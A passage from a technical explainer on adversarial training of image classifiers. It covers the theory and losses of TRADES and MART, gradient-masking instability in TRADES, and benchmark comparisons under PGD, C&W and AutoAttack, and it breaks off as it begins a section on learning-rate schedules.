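Here R\*_nat is the lowest clean error any classifier can achieve, R_φ(f) is the average surrogate loss on clean inputs, and R\*_φ is the lowest possible value of that loss. The function ψ depends on φ and converts excess error into excess surrogate loss, so its inverse converts back. For the hinge loss, ψ(θ) is θ. The bound holds for any data distribution, any measurable f and any λ > 0, as long as φ is never negative and φ(0) is at least 1.

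The average of the last term is at least as large as the boundary error. If x lies within ε of the decision boundary, some permitted x′ makes f(x)·f(x′) zero or negative, and the hinge and logistic losses are at least 1 there. The term is therefore at least 1 for every image that counts toward the boundary error and at least 0 for every other image.

Zhang and colleagues also proved a matching lower bound. For a surrogate loss that approaches zero as the margin grows, and for any target value of R_rob − R\*_nat, there is a distribution, a classifier and a λ for which the inequality is tight up to an arbitrarily small gap, so no better bound of this form can hold for every distribution and classifier. Because the proof only shows that such a case exists, the bound may still be loose for a particular network trained on photographs.

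Their experimental check has the same limitation. They trained a small network to tell MNIST ones from threes at ε = 0.1, and the two sides of the inequality differed by only 0.006 to 0.007. But the network's robust accuracy was about 99.4%, so the error on the left side was itself only about 0.006, and the bound was roughly twice that.

### The loss for many classes

Image classifiers output a probability for each class rather than a single score. Write p for the network's prediction on the clean image and q for its prediction on the attacked one. TRADES minimizes

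CE(x, y) + β · max_{x′} KL(p ‖ q), where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_j p_j log(p_j / q_j)

and β = 1/λ. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two predictions are identical and positive otherwise. The cross-entropy term rewards correct answers on clean images, and the KL penalty rewards answers that stay the same under attack.

Suppose the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on the clean image and 0.6 on the attacked one, with the remainder going to a single other class. The clean loss is −log 0.9 = 0.105. The penalty before weighting is

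0.9 · log(0.9/0.6) + 0.1 · log(0.1/0.4) = 0.226.

The table compares this image with one that the network already gets wrong, where the correct class has a probability of 0.2 before the attack and 0.1 after it.

| Correct-class probability | Clean loss | KL | TRADES, β = 1 | TRADES, β = 6 | PGD-AT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 clean, 0.6 attacked | 0.105 | 0.226 | 0.33 | 1.46 | 0.51 |
| 0.2 clean, 0.1 attacked | 1.609 | 0.044 | 1.65 | 1.88 | 2.30 |

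At β = 6, the penalty makes up 93% of the loss on the correctly classified image but only 14% on the misclassified one. Under PGD-AT, by contrast, the loss on the misclassified image is more than four times the loss on the correctly classified one. The penalty also doesn't use the label, so the network can reduce it on the misclassified image by keeping its wrong prediction stable. MART was designed to address this weakness.

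A network that gives the same prediction for every input has a penalty of zero, so only the clean loss discourages this solution. A very large β therefore pushes the solution in the strip example towards the constant classifier, and training with a β close to zero is nearly the same as ordinary training.

### What the theorem leaves open for deep networks

The theorem assumes two classes, an exact maximum and an average over the whole data distribution, whereas TRADES is usually trained on ten or more classes, with PGD's estimate of the maximum and a finite set of images. Zhang and colleagues describe the extension to many classes and the alternating gradient steps as heuristics. They also leave ψ⁻¹ out of the training loss and use λ to compensate approximately. The theorem does not guarantee that gradient descent on a deep network will reach a low value of the bound, and because it holds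 for every λ, it cannot be used to choose one.

The form of the penalty also changes. In the theorem, λ rescales the scores inside φ, while in the training loss 1/λ multiplies the whole penalty. The bound also relies on the penalty being at least 1 whenever the predicted class changes, which is not true of KL. If the probability of one of two classes falls from 51% to 49%, the predicted class flips, but the KL is only 0.0008. Zhang and colleagues' formula uses cross-entropy with the clean prediction as the target, which gives 0.69 for the same pair. The difference is the entropy of the clean prediction, which KL subtracts. The theorem therefore motivates separating the two errors, but evidence that the resulting loss makes deep networks robust has to come from experiments.

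### The attack and its Gaussian start

One TRADES update, with Zhang and colleagues' settings for CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, goes as follows:

1. Draw a batch of 128 images and compute the clean predictions p.
2. Add Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every pixel value.
3. Take ten PGD steps of size 0.007 that increase KL(p ‖ q), projecting back into the ball after each.
4. Add the clean cross-entropy to β times the KL at the final point, and use the gradient of the sum to update the weights.

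The noise in step 2 is necessary because KL is at its minimum when the attacked image equals the clean one. The gradient of KL with respect to the attacked logits is q − p, which is zero when the predictions match. An attack that started at the clean image would therefore have a zero gradient at all ten steps and return the image unchanged. The penalty would then be zero, and the network would train normally on clean images. PGD-AT doesn't have this problem, because its loss compares the prediction with the true label.

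A standard deviation of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness step, so the noise barely changes the image, but it only has to move the image off the point where the gradient is zero. The attack uses the gradient's sign, so even a tiny gradient then moves a pixel value by the full 0.007, and five such steps are enough to reach the edge of the ball. Mądry and colleagues' random start instead spreads the starting points over the whole ball.

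Because neither the attack nor the penalty uses labels, TRADES can compute both on unlabelled images, as Zhang and colleagues point out. However, the attack maximises any change in the prediction, including changes that don't lead to an error. *Calibrated Adversarial Training* (2021) compared several losses for generating training examples on CIFAR-10. Training on examples generated with KL produced less robustness under ten-step PGD than using cross-entropy or a loss from Carlini and Wagner's attack. The comparison used that paper's own training objective, so the result may not apply to TRADES.

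*Lower Bounds on Cross-Entropy Loss in the Presence of Test-time Adversaries* (2021) examined how well training minimizes the loss. It calculated the lowest cross-entropy possible under attack and compared trained networks with that limit. On the training data of two datasets, PGD-AT came close to the limit, while TRADES remained further away. But PGD-AT trains directly on the loss being compared, whereas TRADES pulls attacked predictions towards the network's own clean predictions. A network with a higher training loss of this kind can also be more accurate on new images, so test results are the more useful comparison.

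### What β buys

Zhang and colleagues trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 with ten values of β and tested each network with PGD-20 at ε = 0.031. The table shows the accuracies for eight of those values, in percent. The last column is clean accuracy minus robust accuracy.

| β | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Boundary error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 91.31 | 26.53 | 64.78 |
| 0.2 | 89.56 | 37.71 | 51.85 |
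| 0.4 | 87.91 | 41.50 | 46.41 |
| 1 | 87.01 | 44.68 | 42.33 |
| 2 | 85.22 | 48.22 | 37.00 |
| 3 | 83.82 | 49.67 | 34.15 |
| 4 | 82.90 | 50.25 | 32.65 |
| 5 | 81.72 | 50.64 | 31.08 |

As β increases, each gain in robust accuracy comes with a larger loss of clean accuracy. Raising β from 0.1 to 1 added 18.2 points of robust accuracy and reduced clean accuracy by 4.3 points. From 2 to 3, the gain and loss were almost equal, and from 4 to 5, robust accuracy rose by 0.4 points while clean accuracy fell by 1.2. Boundary error kept falling through the whole range, but by the end the rise in clean error cancelled most of the benefit. On MNIST, the same range of β raised robust accuracy from 91.09% to 95.65% and reduced clean accuracy by only a quarter of a point. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because the task is easier. They recommend values of β between 1 and 10.

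The main result in the TRADES paper is for a WideResNet-34-10, the architecture that RobustBench lists for Mądry and colleagues' network. The PGD figures for TRADES come from the TRADES paper, and the AutoAttack figures come from RobustBench.

| Network | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-1,000 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRADES, β = 1 | 88.64 | 49.14 | 48.90 | – |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 84.92 | 56.61 | 56.43 | 53.08 |
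| PGD-AT (Mądry and colleagues) | 87.14 | 47.04 | – | 44.04 |

Running PGD for 1,000 steps instead of 20 lowered the accuracy of the TRADES network with β = 6 by only 0.18 points, while AutoAttack lowered it by another 3.35 points. PGD-AT lost about as much under AutoAttack, so TRADES's lead shrank only from 9.6 to 9.0 points. TRADES at β = 6 has 2.2 points more clean error than PGD-AT and 11.3 points less boundary error.

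The objective may not account for all nine points. TRADES trained with ten attack steps instead of seven, its AutoAttack test used a perturbation budget of 0.031 instead of the slightly larger 8/255, and the epoch at which training stops also affects robust accuracy.

The attack inside the penalty matters a great deal. Zhang and colleagues reran an earlier method that alters images with random Gaussian noise instead of an attack, and it had 94.64% clean accuracy but 0.15% accuracy under PGD-20. TRADES won the NeurIPS 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, in which attackers saw only the predicted labels. The organizers scored defences by the average size of the ℓ2 perturbation needed to fool them, and the TRADES entry's average was 11.41% larger than the runner-up's.

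### When TRADES overstates its own robustness

TRADES resembles adversarial logit pairing, an earlier method that penalizes the distance between clean and attacked logits. Researchers abandoned logit pairing after finding that it could cause gradient masking. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* investigated whether TRADES has the same fault, and in doing so found the CIFAR-100 runs whose PGD accuracy depended heavily on the random seed.

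The experiments trained ResNet-18 for 200 epochs with a ten-step attack at a budget of 8/255. The default settings were β = 3, a batch size of 256 and a constant learning rate of 0.1. After each epoch the researchers measured accuracy under PGD-10 on validation images, and kept the network with the highest score. They counted a run as unstable if its PGD-10 accuracy was at least eight points above its accuracy under Square Attack, because a black-box attack that beats a white-box one is a sign of gradient masking.

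In one typical pair of runs, the stable network had 24.41% accuracy under PGD-10, 24.26% under Square Attack and 20.27% under the full AutoAttack. The unstable network had higher accuracy on clean data and under PGD-10 (28.72%), but only 12.15% under Square Attack and 10.42% under AutoAttack, about half the stable network's accuracy under each.

The next table shows how many of ten CIFAR-100 runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.1.

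| β | Batch size 128 | Batch size 256 | Batch size 512 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 3 | 10 | 7 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Training was less stable at a high learning rate. With β = 3 and a batch size of 128, all ten runs were unstable at a learning rate of 0.05 and none at 0.01. At β = 1, lowering the rate to 0.01 didn't help. Reducing the learning rate during training didn't help either. With two tenfold cuts, three runs at β = 1 averaged 28.80% accuracy under PGD-10 and 4.82% under AutoAttack.

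The number of classes also seemed to matter. With a batch size of 256 and β = 1, one of six runs was unstable on CIFAR-10 and all ten were unstable on CIFAR-100. On Tiny ImageNet, which has 200 classes, two of three runs were unstable at β = 1 and all three at β = 3. At that batch size, no run with β = 6 was unstable on any of the three datasets. Zhang and colleagues' best-known network, trained on CIFAR-10 with β = 6, is therefore at the safer end of the range, and its AutoAttack score includes Square Attack. Their β sweep used PGD-20, a batch size of 128 and a learning rate of 0.1, so its robust accuracies at low β are less reliable and could be too high.

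#### Detecting it during training

Running Square Attack after every epoch would be slow. The researchers instead used the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which they could compute from the PGD examples that validation already produced. If g is the gradient of the loss at the attack's final point x^K, then

FOSC = ε‖g‖₁ − (x^K − x)·g.

FOSC estimates how much further the loss would rise if the attack moved from its final point to the best corner of the ball and the gradient stayed constant. For example, with two pixel values, ε = 0.03 and g = (2, −1), the best corner is (0.03, −0.03). An attack that ends there has a FOSC of 0.09 − 0.09 = 0. An attack that ends at (−0.03, −0.03) has a FOSC of 0.09 + 0.03 = 0.12, so the loss could still rise by an estimated 0.12. A high average FOSC suggests that the loss surface is too rugged for PGD to search well. FOSC is also zero when the gradient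 is zero, so it would miss the gradient masking that overconfident networks cause.

In the unstable runs, FOSC jumped suddenly while PGD-10 accuracy barely moved. In the run the researchers examined most closely, this happened at epoch 102. The gap between accuracy on clean and attacked training images collapsed at about the same time, and in some epochs the network was more accurate on the attacked images. The gradient of the KL penalty spiked in several batches, while the gradient of the clean loss stayed fairly steady. The researchers concluded that the network had overfitted to the training attack. Because the penalty compares two of the network's own outputs, training can reduce it by making the gradients useless to the attack instead of making the predictions stable. The measurements fit this explanation but don't establish causation.

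#### The proposed remedy

Some runs recovered without help. In these, clean training accuracy dipped slightly and FOSC fell to almost zero in the same epoch, as if a difficult batch had pushed the weights out of a bad region. The remedy imitates this by adding Gaussian noise to the images in the first ten batches of an epoch whenever FOSC exceeded a threshold at the end of the previous one. The training program also does not save a network whose FOSC is above the threshold, even if its PGD accuracy is high.

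With the default settings and the same seeds as the unstable runs, the average results were as follows, in percent.

| Runs | Clean | PGD-10 | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stable | 53.42 | 24.40 | 20.09 |
| Unstable | 54.24 | 27.63 | 12.92 |
| Unstable seeds with the remedy | 52.90 | 24.50 | 19.99 |

The remedy restored AutoAttack accuracy to the level of the stable runs but lowered clean accuracy by about half a point. Adversarial weight perturbation, an established technique that also perturbs the network's weights during training, did not solve the problem. A larger β or a larger batch prevents most cases without a new technique, although a larger β lowers clean accuracy. With any of these options, comparing PGD and Square Attack on the finished network is a safeguard that takes little compute.

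### The decoupled KL loss

The KL penalty affects the clean prediction as well as the attacked one. Cui, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Kullback-Leibler Divergence Loss*, separated these effects by showing that KL has the same gradients as the sum of two simpler losses:

- A cross-entropy, −Σ_j p_j log q_j, with p held fixed, moves the attacked prediction towards the clean one.
- A weighted squared error, ¼ Σ_j Σ_k p_j p_k (Δm_jk − Δn_jk)², moves the clean logits towards the attacked ones. Δm_jk is the difference between the clean logits of classes j and k, and Δn_jk is the same difference for the attacked image. The weights p_j p_k and the attacked logits are held fixed.

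The earlier example shows the effect on clean accuracy. With probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, the clean logits differ by log 9 = 2.20, and with 0.6 and 0.4, the attacked logits differ by log 1.5 = 0.41. The gradient of the KL term with respect to the correct class's clean logit is 0.9 × 0.1 × (2.20 − 0.41) = 0.16, so gradient descent on this term lowers that logit. The clean cross-entropy has a gradient of −0.1 there, which raises the logit. At β = 6, the weighted KL gradient is 0.97, almost ten times the size of the cross-entropy gradient. A real update combines all these effects because the same weights produce both predictions, but the calculation still shows why a large β makes a network less confident on clean images.

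The NeurIPS 2024 version of the loss lets the squared error act on the attacked logits too, and it replaces weights based on a single image's prediction, which may be wrong, with weights based on averages for the whole class. Cui and colleagues' extended version also smooths the weights by raising them to the power of 0.4. With only two classes, a prediction of 0.9 gets about nine times the weight of a prediction of 0.99, and smoothing reduces this to about 2.4 times.

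On CIFAR-100, plain KL gave 62.87% clean accuracy and 30.29% accuracy under AutoAttack. Letting the squared error act on both sets of logits hardly changed these results (62.69% and 30.42%). Smoothing the weights raised them to 64.15% and 31.70%, and adding class averages raised them to 65.76% and 31.91%. Most of the robustness gain came from smoothing the weights, while the class averages mainly helped clean accuracy.

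On CIFAR-10, RobustBench lists the NeurIPS version, trained without extra data on WideResNet-34-10, at 85.31% clean accuracy and 57.09% under AutoAttack. Its robust accuracy is four points higher than the original TRADES network's, and its clean accuracy is slightly higher. Training practice also improved between 2019 and 2024, and adversarial weight perturbation had already reached 56.17% robust accuracy with the same architecture in 2020.

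## MART and the weight given to misclassified examples

Under TRADES, a network can lower its penalty on a misclassified image by keeping the wrong prediction stable. Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) gives such images a larger share of the penalty and also compares the prediction under attack with the true label. Wang, Zou and colleagues (2020) proposed it in *Improving Adversarial Robustness Requires Revisiting Misclassified Examples* after noticing that an image the network already gets wrong has no adversarial examples under the usual definition, which requires a correct prediction to become wrong. PGD-AT attacks these images anyway and treats them like all the others.

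### The experiment behind MART

The researchers trained an eight-layer network on CIFAR-10 with PGD-AT. It misclassified 13% of the training images (about 6,500) without any attack. They took these images and an equally large set that the network classified correctly, then retrained the network several times, changing how they treated one of the two sets. They measured the effect of each change by the network's accuracy on the test images under PGD-20.

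Leaving the misclassified images unperturbed lowered robust accuracy sharply, while leaving the correctly classified ones unperturbed lowered it only slightly. Attacking the misclassified images with a weaker method made almost no difference, but the same change on the correctly classified images lowered robust accuracy somewhat. Adding a penalty on the difference between clean and attacked predictions clearly raised robust accuracy when applied to the misclassified images, and raised it less when applied to the correctly classified ones.

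Wang, Zou and colleagues concluded that misclassified images need to be attacked during training, that the choice of attack on them hardly matters, and that the loss applied to them matters a great deal. MART therefore keeps the ordinary PGD attack and changes only the loss. However, images that a network gets wrong after training also tend to be ambiguous or unusual, so their experimental results could reflect the difficulty of the images as much as the misclassification.

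### From counting errors to a loss

Write h(x) for the class that the network predicts for the clean image and h(x′) for its prediction under attack. For a correctly classified image, MART counts one error if h(x′) differs from the label y. For a misclassified image, it counts a second error if h(x′) also differs from h(x). With 1(·) equal to 1 when the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, the count for any image is

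1(h(x′) ≠ y) + 1(h(x′) ≠ h(x)) · 1(h(x) ≠ y).

If the network misclassifies the clean image, its prediction under attack can't match both the true label and the wrong clean prediction, so the count of mismatches is at least 1. It is 2 if the attack moves the prediction to a third class. The count is 0 only if the network classifies the clean image correctly and keeps that prediction under attack.

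Like TRADES, MART replaces the count with smooth functions, one for each of its three parts. As before, p is the network's prediction on the clean image and q its prediction on the attacked one. The KL divergence from TRADES replaces the second part, and 1 − p_y, the probability that the network gives to all the wrong classes together, replaces the third. The first part becomes a boosted cross-entropy:

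BCE(x′, y) = −log q_y − log(1 − max_{k≠y} q_k).

The full loss is

BCE(x′, y) + λ · KL(p ‖ q) · (1 − p_y).

The abbreviation BCE can be confusing because it usually stands for binary cross-entropy. That loss treats every class as a separate yes-or-no question and would add −log(1 − q_k) for each wrong class. MART adds this term only for the wrong class with the highest probability.

The added term corrects the fault in plain cross-entropy shown by the two perturbations in the PGD-AT example. The boosted version assigns a loss of 1.27 to the harmless perturbation (probabilities of 40%, 30% and 30%) and 1.60 to the perturbation that fools the network (45% and 55%), so the more harmful perturbation now has the higher loss. However, MART's training attack still maximizes plain cross-entropy, so the correction affects only the weight update.

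Replacing the third part with 1 − p_y makes the weight change gradually. The weight then measures how little probability the network assigns to the true class, which doesn't track misclassification exactly. With ten classes, a network can classify an image correctly while assigning the correct class a probability of only 40%, and this image gets a weight of 0.6. Another image, with 45% for the correct class and 50% for a wrong one, is misclassified but gets a weight of only 0.55.

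MART also lacks the separate cross-entropy loss on clean images that TRADES always includes. The clean prediction enters MART's loss only through the KL term and its weight. If the attack doesn't change the prediction, the KL is zero and the weight does not push the network to become more confident on the clean image. This could lower clean accuracy, and MART's is usually lower in the comparisons below.

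### Two images at λ = 5

Suppose there are two classes, and the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9 on a clean image and 0.6 under attack. The KL is 0.226 and the weight is 0.1, so the penalty is 5 × 0.226 × 0.1 = 0.11. On a second image, the probabilities are 0.3 and 0.1. The KL is smaller, at 0.154, but the weight is 0.7, so the penalty is 0.54. The last column of the table shows the penalty that TRADES would apply at β = 5.

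| Correct-class probability | Boosted cross-entropy | KL | Weight | MART penalty | TRADES penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 clean, 0.6 attacked | 1.02 | 0.226 | 0.1 | 0.11 | 1.13 |
| 0.3 clean, 0.1 attacked | 4.61 | 0.154 | 0.7 | 0.54 | 0.77 |

The TRADES penalty is larger for the first image, while the MART penalty is almost five times as large for the second, which is misclassified. But the penalty is only about a tenth of MART's total loss on either image. Most of MART's emphasis on the misclassified image comes from the boosted cross-entropy, which is 4.5 times as large for that image as for the first. With two classes, boosted cross-entropy is exactly twice plain cross-entropy, so the PGD-AT loss would also be 4.5 times as large for the second image. In this respect, MART is closer to PGD-AT with an added penalty than to TRADES with different weights.

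The example also shows why λ and β are not interchangeable. A λ of 5 gives an effective coefficient of 0.5 on the first image and 3.5 on the second, and this coefficient falls as the network grows more confident during training.

### Ablations, results and settings

Wang, Zou and colleagues found that robust accuracy fell when they removed the weight from the KL penalty, and also when they replaced the boosted cross-entropy with the plain one. In their main comparisons, MART was more robust than PGD-AT and TRADES on both ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10. On the larger network, MART led at both the best checkpoint (the saved copy with the highest robust accuracy) and the last one. These tests used FGSM, PGD and a version of Carlini and Wagner's attack, since AutoAttack did not exist yet.

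The MART paper uses different learning rates and weight decays in different experiments, and both settings affect robust accuracy. The published code has one training script for ResNet-18 and another for WideResNet. Anyone who follows the instructions runs each script without options and so gets its default values. Results labelled "MART" therefore can't be compared unless their settings are stated.

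The code comes with the trained ResNet-18 and WideResNet-34-10, as well as a WideResNet-28-10 trained on CIFAR-10 and an additional 500,000 unlabelled images.

### The claimed lead under AutoAttack

MART's highest reported score came from a network trained with additional unlabelled images. Such methods train an ordinary network on the labelled images, use it to predict labels for the unlabelled ones, and then run adversarial training on both sets. The closest competing method was RST (robust self-training), which does the same with a TRADES-based loss. In the MART paper's table, MART scored 1.94 points higher than RST under PGD-20. RobustBench has since tested the released versions of both networks with AutoAttack.

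| Network | Clean, MART paper | Clean, released network | PGD-20, MART paper | AutoAttack, released network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MART with unlabelled images | 86.30 | 87.50 | 65.04 | 56.29 |
| RST | 89.70 | 89.69 | 63.10 | 59.53 |

Under AutoAttack, robust accuracy is 3.57 points lower for RST and 8.75 points lower for MART. MART therefore goes from leading RST by nearly two points to trailing it by 3.24, and its clean accuracy is also lower than RST's.

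The clean accuracies suggest that the released MART network is not the one in the paper's table. MART's two figures differ by 120 of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images, while RST's differ by only one, which rounding could explain. Some of the 8.75 points may therefore come from a change of network rather than from the stronger attack. The 56.29% is still a sound measurement of the released network, and it is only slightly above the 56.03% of UAT, another 2019 method that trains on unlabelled images.

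Severe gradient masking is unlikely to be the cause. RobustBench does not flag the MART entry as potentially unreliable, so Square Attack found little that the gradient-based attacks had missed. For RST, Croce and Hein report that Auto-PGD left 61.74% accuracy with cross-entropy and 59.54% with the targeted DLR loss, the latter almost the same as the full AutoAttack. So nearly all of the additional drop in accuracy came from changing the loss that the attack maximizes.

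### The three objectives under one protocol

A fairer test trains all three objectives with the same settings. Gonçalves, Huang and colleagues (2026) did this in *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* to obtain baselines for their add-on module. They trained every network for 100 epochs at a budget of 8/255, with a ten-step attack, a batch size of 128 and a weight decay of 0.0005. The learning rate started at 0.1 and fell tenfold at epoch 75 and again at epoch 90. The table gives their CIFAR-10 accuracies without the module. C&W is a 30-step attack with Carlini and Wagner's loss, which is the highest logit among the wrong classes minus the logit of the correct class.

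| Network | Objective | Clean | PGD-20 | PGD-100 | C&W | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | PGD-AT | 85.04 | 49.12 | 47.51 | 48.19 | 44.28 |
| ResNet-18 | TRADES | 84.02 | 51.59 | 50.48 | 48.93 | 46.98 |
| ResNet-18 | MART | 81.92 | 52.12 | 51.08 | 48.25 | 45.88 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | PGD-AT | 87.57 | 51.58 | 49.83 | 51.60 | 48.18 |
| WideResNet-34-10 | TRADES | 86.39 | 52.69 | 50.86 | 52.12 | 49.33 |
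| WideResNet-34-10 | MART | 86.79 | 53.05 | 51.08 | 51.00 | 48.51 |

MART is best under PGD-20 and PGD-100 on both networks, and TRADES is best under C&W and AutoAttack. On the WideResNet, MART falls below PGD-AT under C&W. The gaps are much smaller than the original papers suggest. Under AutoAttack, TRADES leads PGD-AT by 2.7 points on ResNet-18 and by 1.2 on the WideResNet, and MART falls between them on both networks.

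The order changes again with the dataset. Each cell below gives accuracy under PGD-20 and then under AutoAttack.

| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 25.17 / 21.26 | 27.44 / 23.05 | 27.41 / 22.19 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | 26.53 / 23.70 | 28.31 / 25.51 | 26.97 / 23.96 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 20.34 / 16.42 | 20.74 / 14.80 | 22.21 / 16.92 |
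| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 22.84 / 18.79 | 24.09 / 18.20 | 24.86 / 19.31 |

On CIFAR-100, TRADES leads under both PGD-20 and AutoAttack, though its PGD-20 lead on ResNet-18 is only 0.03 points. On Tiny ImageNet, MART leads under both attacks, and TRADES ranks second under PGD-20 but last under AutoAttack.

These tables deserve some caution because each result is a single figure with no measure of variation between training runs, and several of the gaps are under one point. Every objective also used the same learning rate and weight decay, which may suit one objective better than another. In the WideResNet results for MART combined with an add-on called RiFT, the CIFAR-10 figures are identical to those for TRADES with RiFT, and the CIFAR-100 figures are identical to those for PGD-AT with RiFT, which suggests careless copying. The rows used here show no such duplication.

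#### A vision transformer

Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, compared the objectives on ViT-B, a vision transformer, which cuts an image into patches and computes how each patch relates to the others. They started with a network already trained to classify ImageNet photographs and trained it on CIFAR-10 for 40 epochs with each objective at a budget of 8/255. They ran each objective twice, once updating all the weights and once updating only the 3.6% that received the largest gradients in a short trial run.

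| Weights updated | Objective | Clean | PGD-20 | C&W, 20 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | PGD-AT | 85.04 | 43.60 | 44.57 | 41.16 |
| All | TRADES | 86.24 | 42.88 | 43.61 | 41.38 |
| All | MART | 75.91 | 48.73 | 46.12 | 44.73 |
| 3.6% | PGD-AT | 82.55 | 44.41 | 44.87 | 41.61 |
| 3.6% | TRADES | 87.00 | 43.07 | 43.06 | 41.04 |
| 3.6% | MART | 70.68 | 45.12 | 41.39 | 40.50 |

With all weights updated, MART has the highest accuracy under every attack. It is 3.35 points more accurate than TRADES under AutoAttack, but its clean accuracy is 10.33 points lower. Its boundary error, as the TRADES paper defines it, is therefore 13.7 points lower than that of TRADES.

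MART may be the better objective here, or it may only be at a different point in the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. A larger β would also lower TRADES's clean accuracy and probably raise its robust accuracy. Distinguishing these explanations would require comparing the two objectives at equal clean accuracy, which isn't possible with one run of each.

When only 3.6% of the weights changed, MART still had the highest accuracy under PGD-20 but the lowest under AutoAttack, and its clean accuracy fell to 70.68%. MART also ranked first under PGD-20 and last under AutoAttack with LNLoRA, a method that adds small trainable matrices to a frozen network. Its accuracy under PGD-20 was 42.17%, against 41.79% for PGD-AT and 39.47% for TRADES, but under AutoAttack it was 37.31%, against 39.07% for PGD-AT and 37.38% for TRADES. Wang, Ding and Wang suggest that MART depends on its weighting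 of individual images and needs all of the network's parameters to benefit from that weighting, but they did not test this explanation separately.

### Why the order depends on the attack

AutoAttack differs from PGD-20 in several ways, including the number of steps and the loss. The extra steps do not explain MART's fall. Going from 20 to 100 steps of PGD lowers MART's accuracy by 1.04 points on ResNet-18, 1.97 on WideResNet-34-10 and 0.16 on the vision transformer, and the other objectives lose about as much or more. The effect of changing the loss varies much more. The next table shows how many points of accuracy each network loses when C&W replaces PGD-20, calculated from the two sets of results above with all weights updated. A negative number means C&W was the weaker attack.

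| Dataset and network | PGD-AT | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 0.93 | 2.66 | 3.87 |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.02 | 0.57 | 2.05 |
| CIFAR-10, ViT-B | −0.97 | −0.73 | 2.61 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 0.89 | 3.02 | 2.45 |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-34-10 | −0.02 | 1.27 | 1.15 |
| Tiny ImageNet, ResNet-18 | 1.38 | 3.91 | 2.87 |
| Tiny ImageNet, WideResNet-34-10 | 1.22 | 4.33 | 3.13 |

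Cross-entropy attacks overstate MART's robustness the most on CIFAR-10. On the two datasets with more classes, they overstate TRADES's robustness the most, which is why TRADES loses second place on Tiny ImageNet. PGD-AT's robust accuracy changes least in every row except ViT-B, where C&W is slightly weaker than PGD-20 against both PGD-AT and TRADES.

MART's boosted loss offers one possible explanation for the CIFAR-10 results. Plain cross-entropy depends only on the probability of the correct class, so an attack that maximizes it is unaffected by how the remaining probability is divided among the wrong classes. MART's second term depends on that division. If the correct class has 40% under attack and one wrong class has the other 60%, the boosted loss is 1.83. If nine wrong classes share the 60% equally, the loss is 0.99 and the network still classifies the image correctly. Training can therefore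 reduce the loss by spreading probability over the wrong classes at the points that a cross-entropy attack finds. C&W and the targeted DLR attack target single wrong classes, so they may find nearby points where one of those classes overtakes the correct one. This explanation is incomplete, because TRADES has no such term and loses even more on CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet.

*Imbalanced Gradients* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2020) describes how attacks based on logit differences can fail too. (Ma and one of his co-authors, James Bailey, also worked on MART.) The gradient of the C&W loss is the sum of the gradients of its two parts, the highest wrong logit and the negative of the correct one. If these two gradients point in opposite directions and one is much larger, the attack follows the larger one even when the other leads to an adversarial example. In the paper's one-dimensional illustration,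 an input at 0 may move as far as −2 or +2. The correct logit falls quickly towards +2, so the attack goes there, but the input is still correctly classified at +2, and the adversarial example is at −2.

The usual checks for gradient masking do not detect this, because the gradients exist and are accurate. Ma and colleagues' attack first maximizes the two parts separately, alternating between them over several restarts, and then maximizes the full difference. On six of 17 defences, it lowered robust accuracy by over two points more than the best previous single attack did. Adversarial interpolation, whose robustness is also overestimated under cross-entropy attacks, had highly imbalanced gradients, while plain PGD-AT had fairly balanced ones. Ma and colleagues identify label smoothing, which trains a network towards slightly uncertain labels, as a major cause of the imbalance.

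Like MART, other methods that treat training images unequally have looked more robust under some attacks than under others, some by a wider margin than MART. In Croce and Hein's tests, MMA, which adapts the perturbation budget to each image, has 50.12% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but 41.74% with targeted DLR. *Improving Adversarial Robustness by Putting More Regularizations on Less Robust Samples* (2022) examined GAIR-AT, which gives training images different weights, and found that GAIR-AT's accuracy held up under PGD and Auto-PGD with cross-entropy but dropped under targeted DLR, FAB and Square Attack. The paper attributes GAIR-AT's apparent robustness to gradient masking.

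Unequal weights don't always cause such a drop. ARoW, the method proposed in the same paper, penalizes less robust images more heavily, much as MART does, yet its accuracy stayed stable across all the attacks. A drop can also occur when all images are weighted equally. In Croce and Hein's tests, the accuracy of a WideResNet-34-20 trained with plain PGD-AT and early stopping fell from 57.00% under cross-entropy to 53.43% under targeted DLR.

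## Stepwise, cosine and cyclic learning-rate schedules

PGD-AT, TRADES and MART use different losses but update the weights the same way. For each batch, the optimizer computes the gradient g of the loss with respect to the weights θ and replaces θ with θ − ηg, where η is the learning rate. Most papers also use momentum, which carries over part of the previous updates. A schedule changes η during training. Schedules differ in shape and length, and many published comparisons change both at once.

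### The three formulas

Let t be the number of epochs completed and T the total.

- A stepwise schedule (also called multistep or piecewise) is η(t) = η₀ · 0.1^k(t), where η₀ is the initial rate and k(t) is the number of drops so far.
- A cosine schedule is η(t) = ½η₀ · (1 + cos(πt/T)), which falls smoothly from η₀ to zero.
- A cyclic schedule with its peak at epoch P is η(t) = η_max · t/P before the peak and η_max · (T − t)/(T − P) after it.

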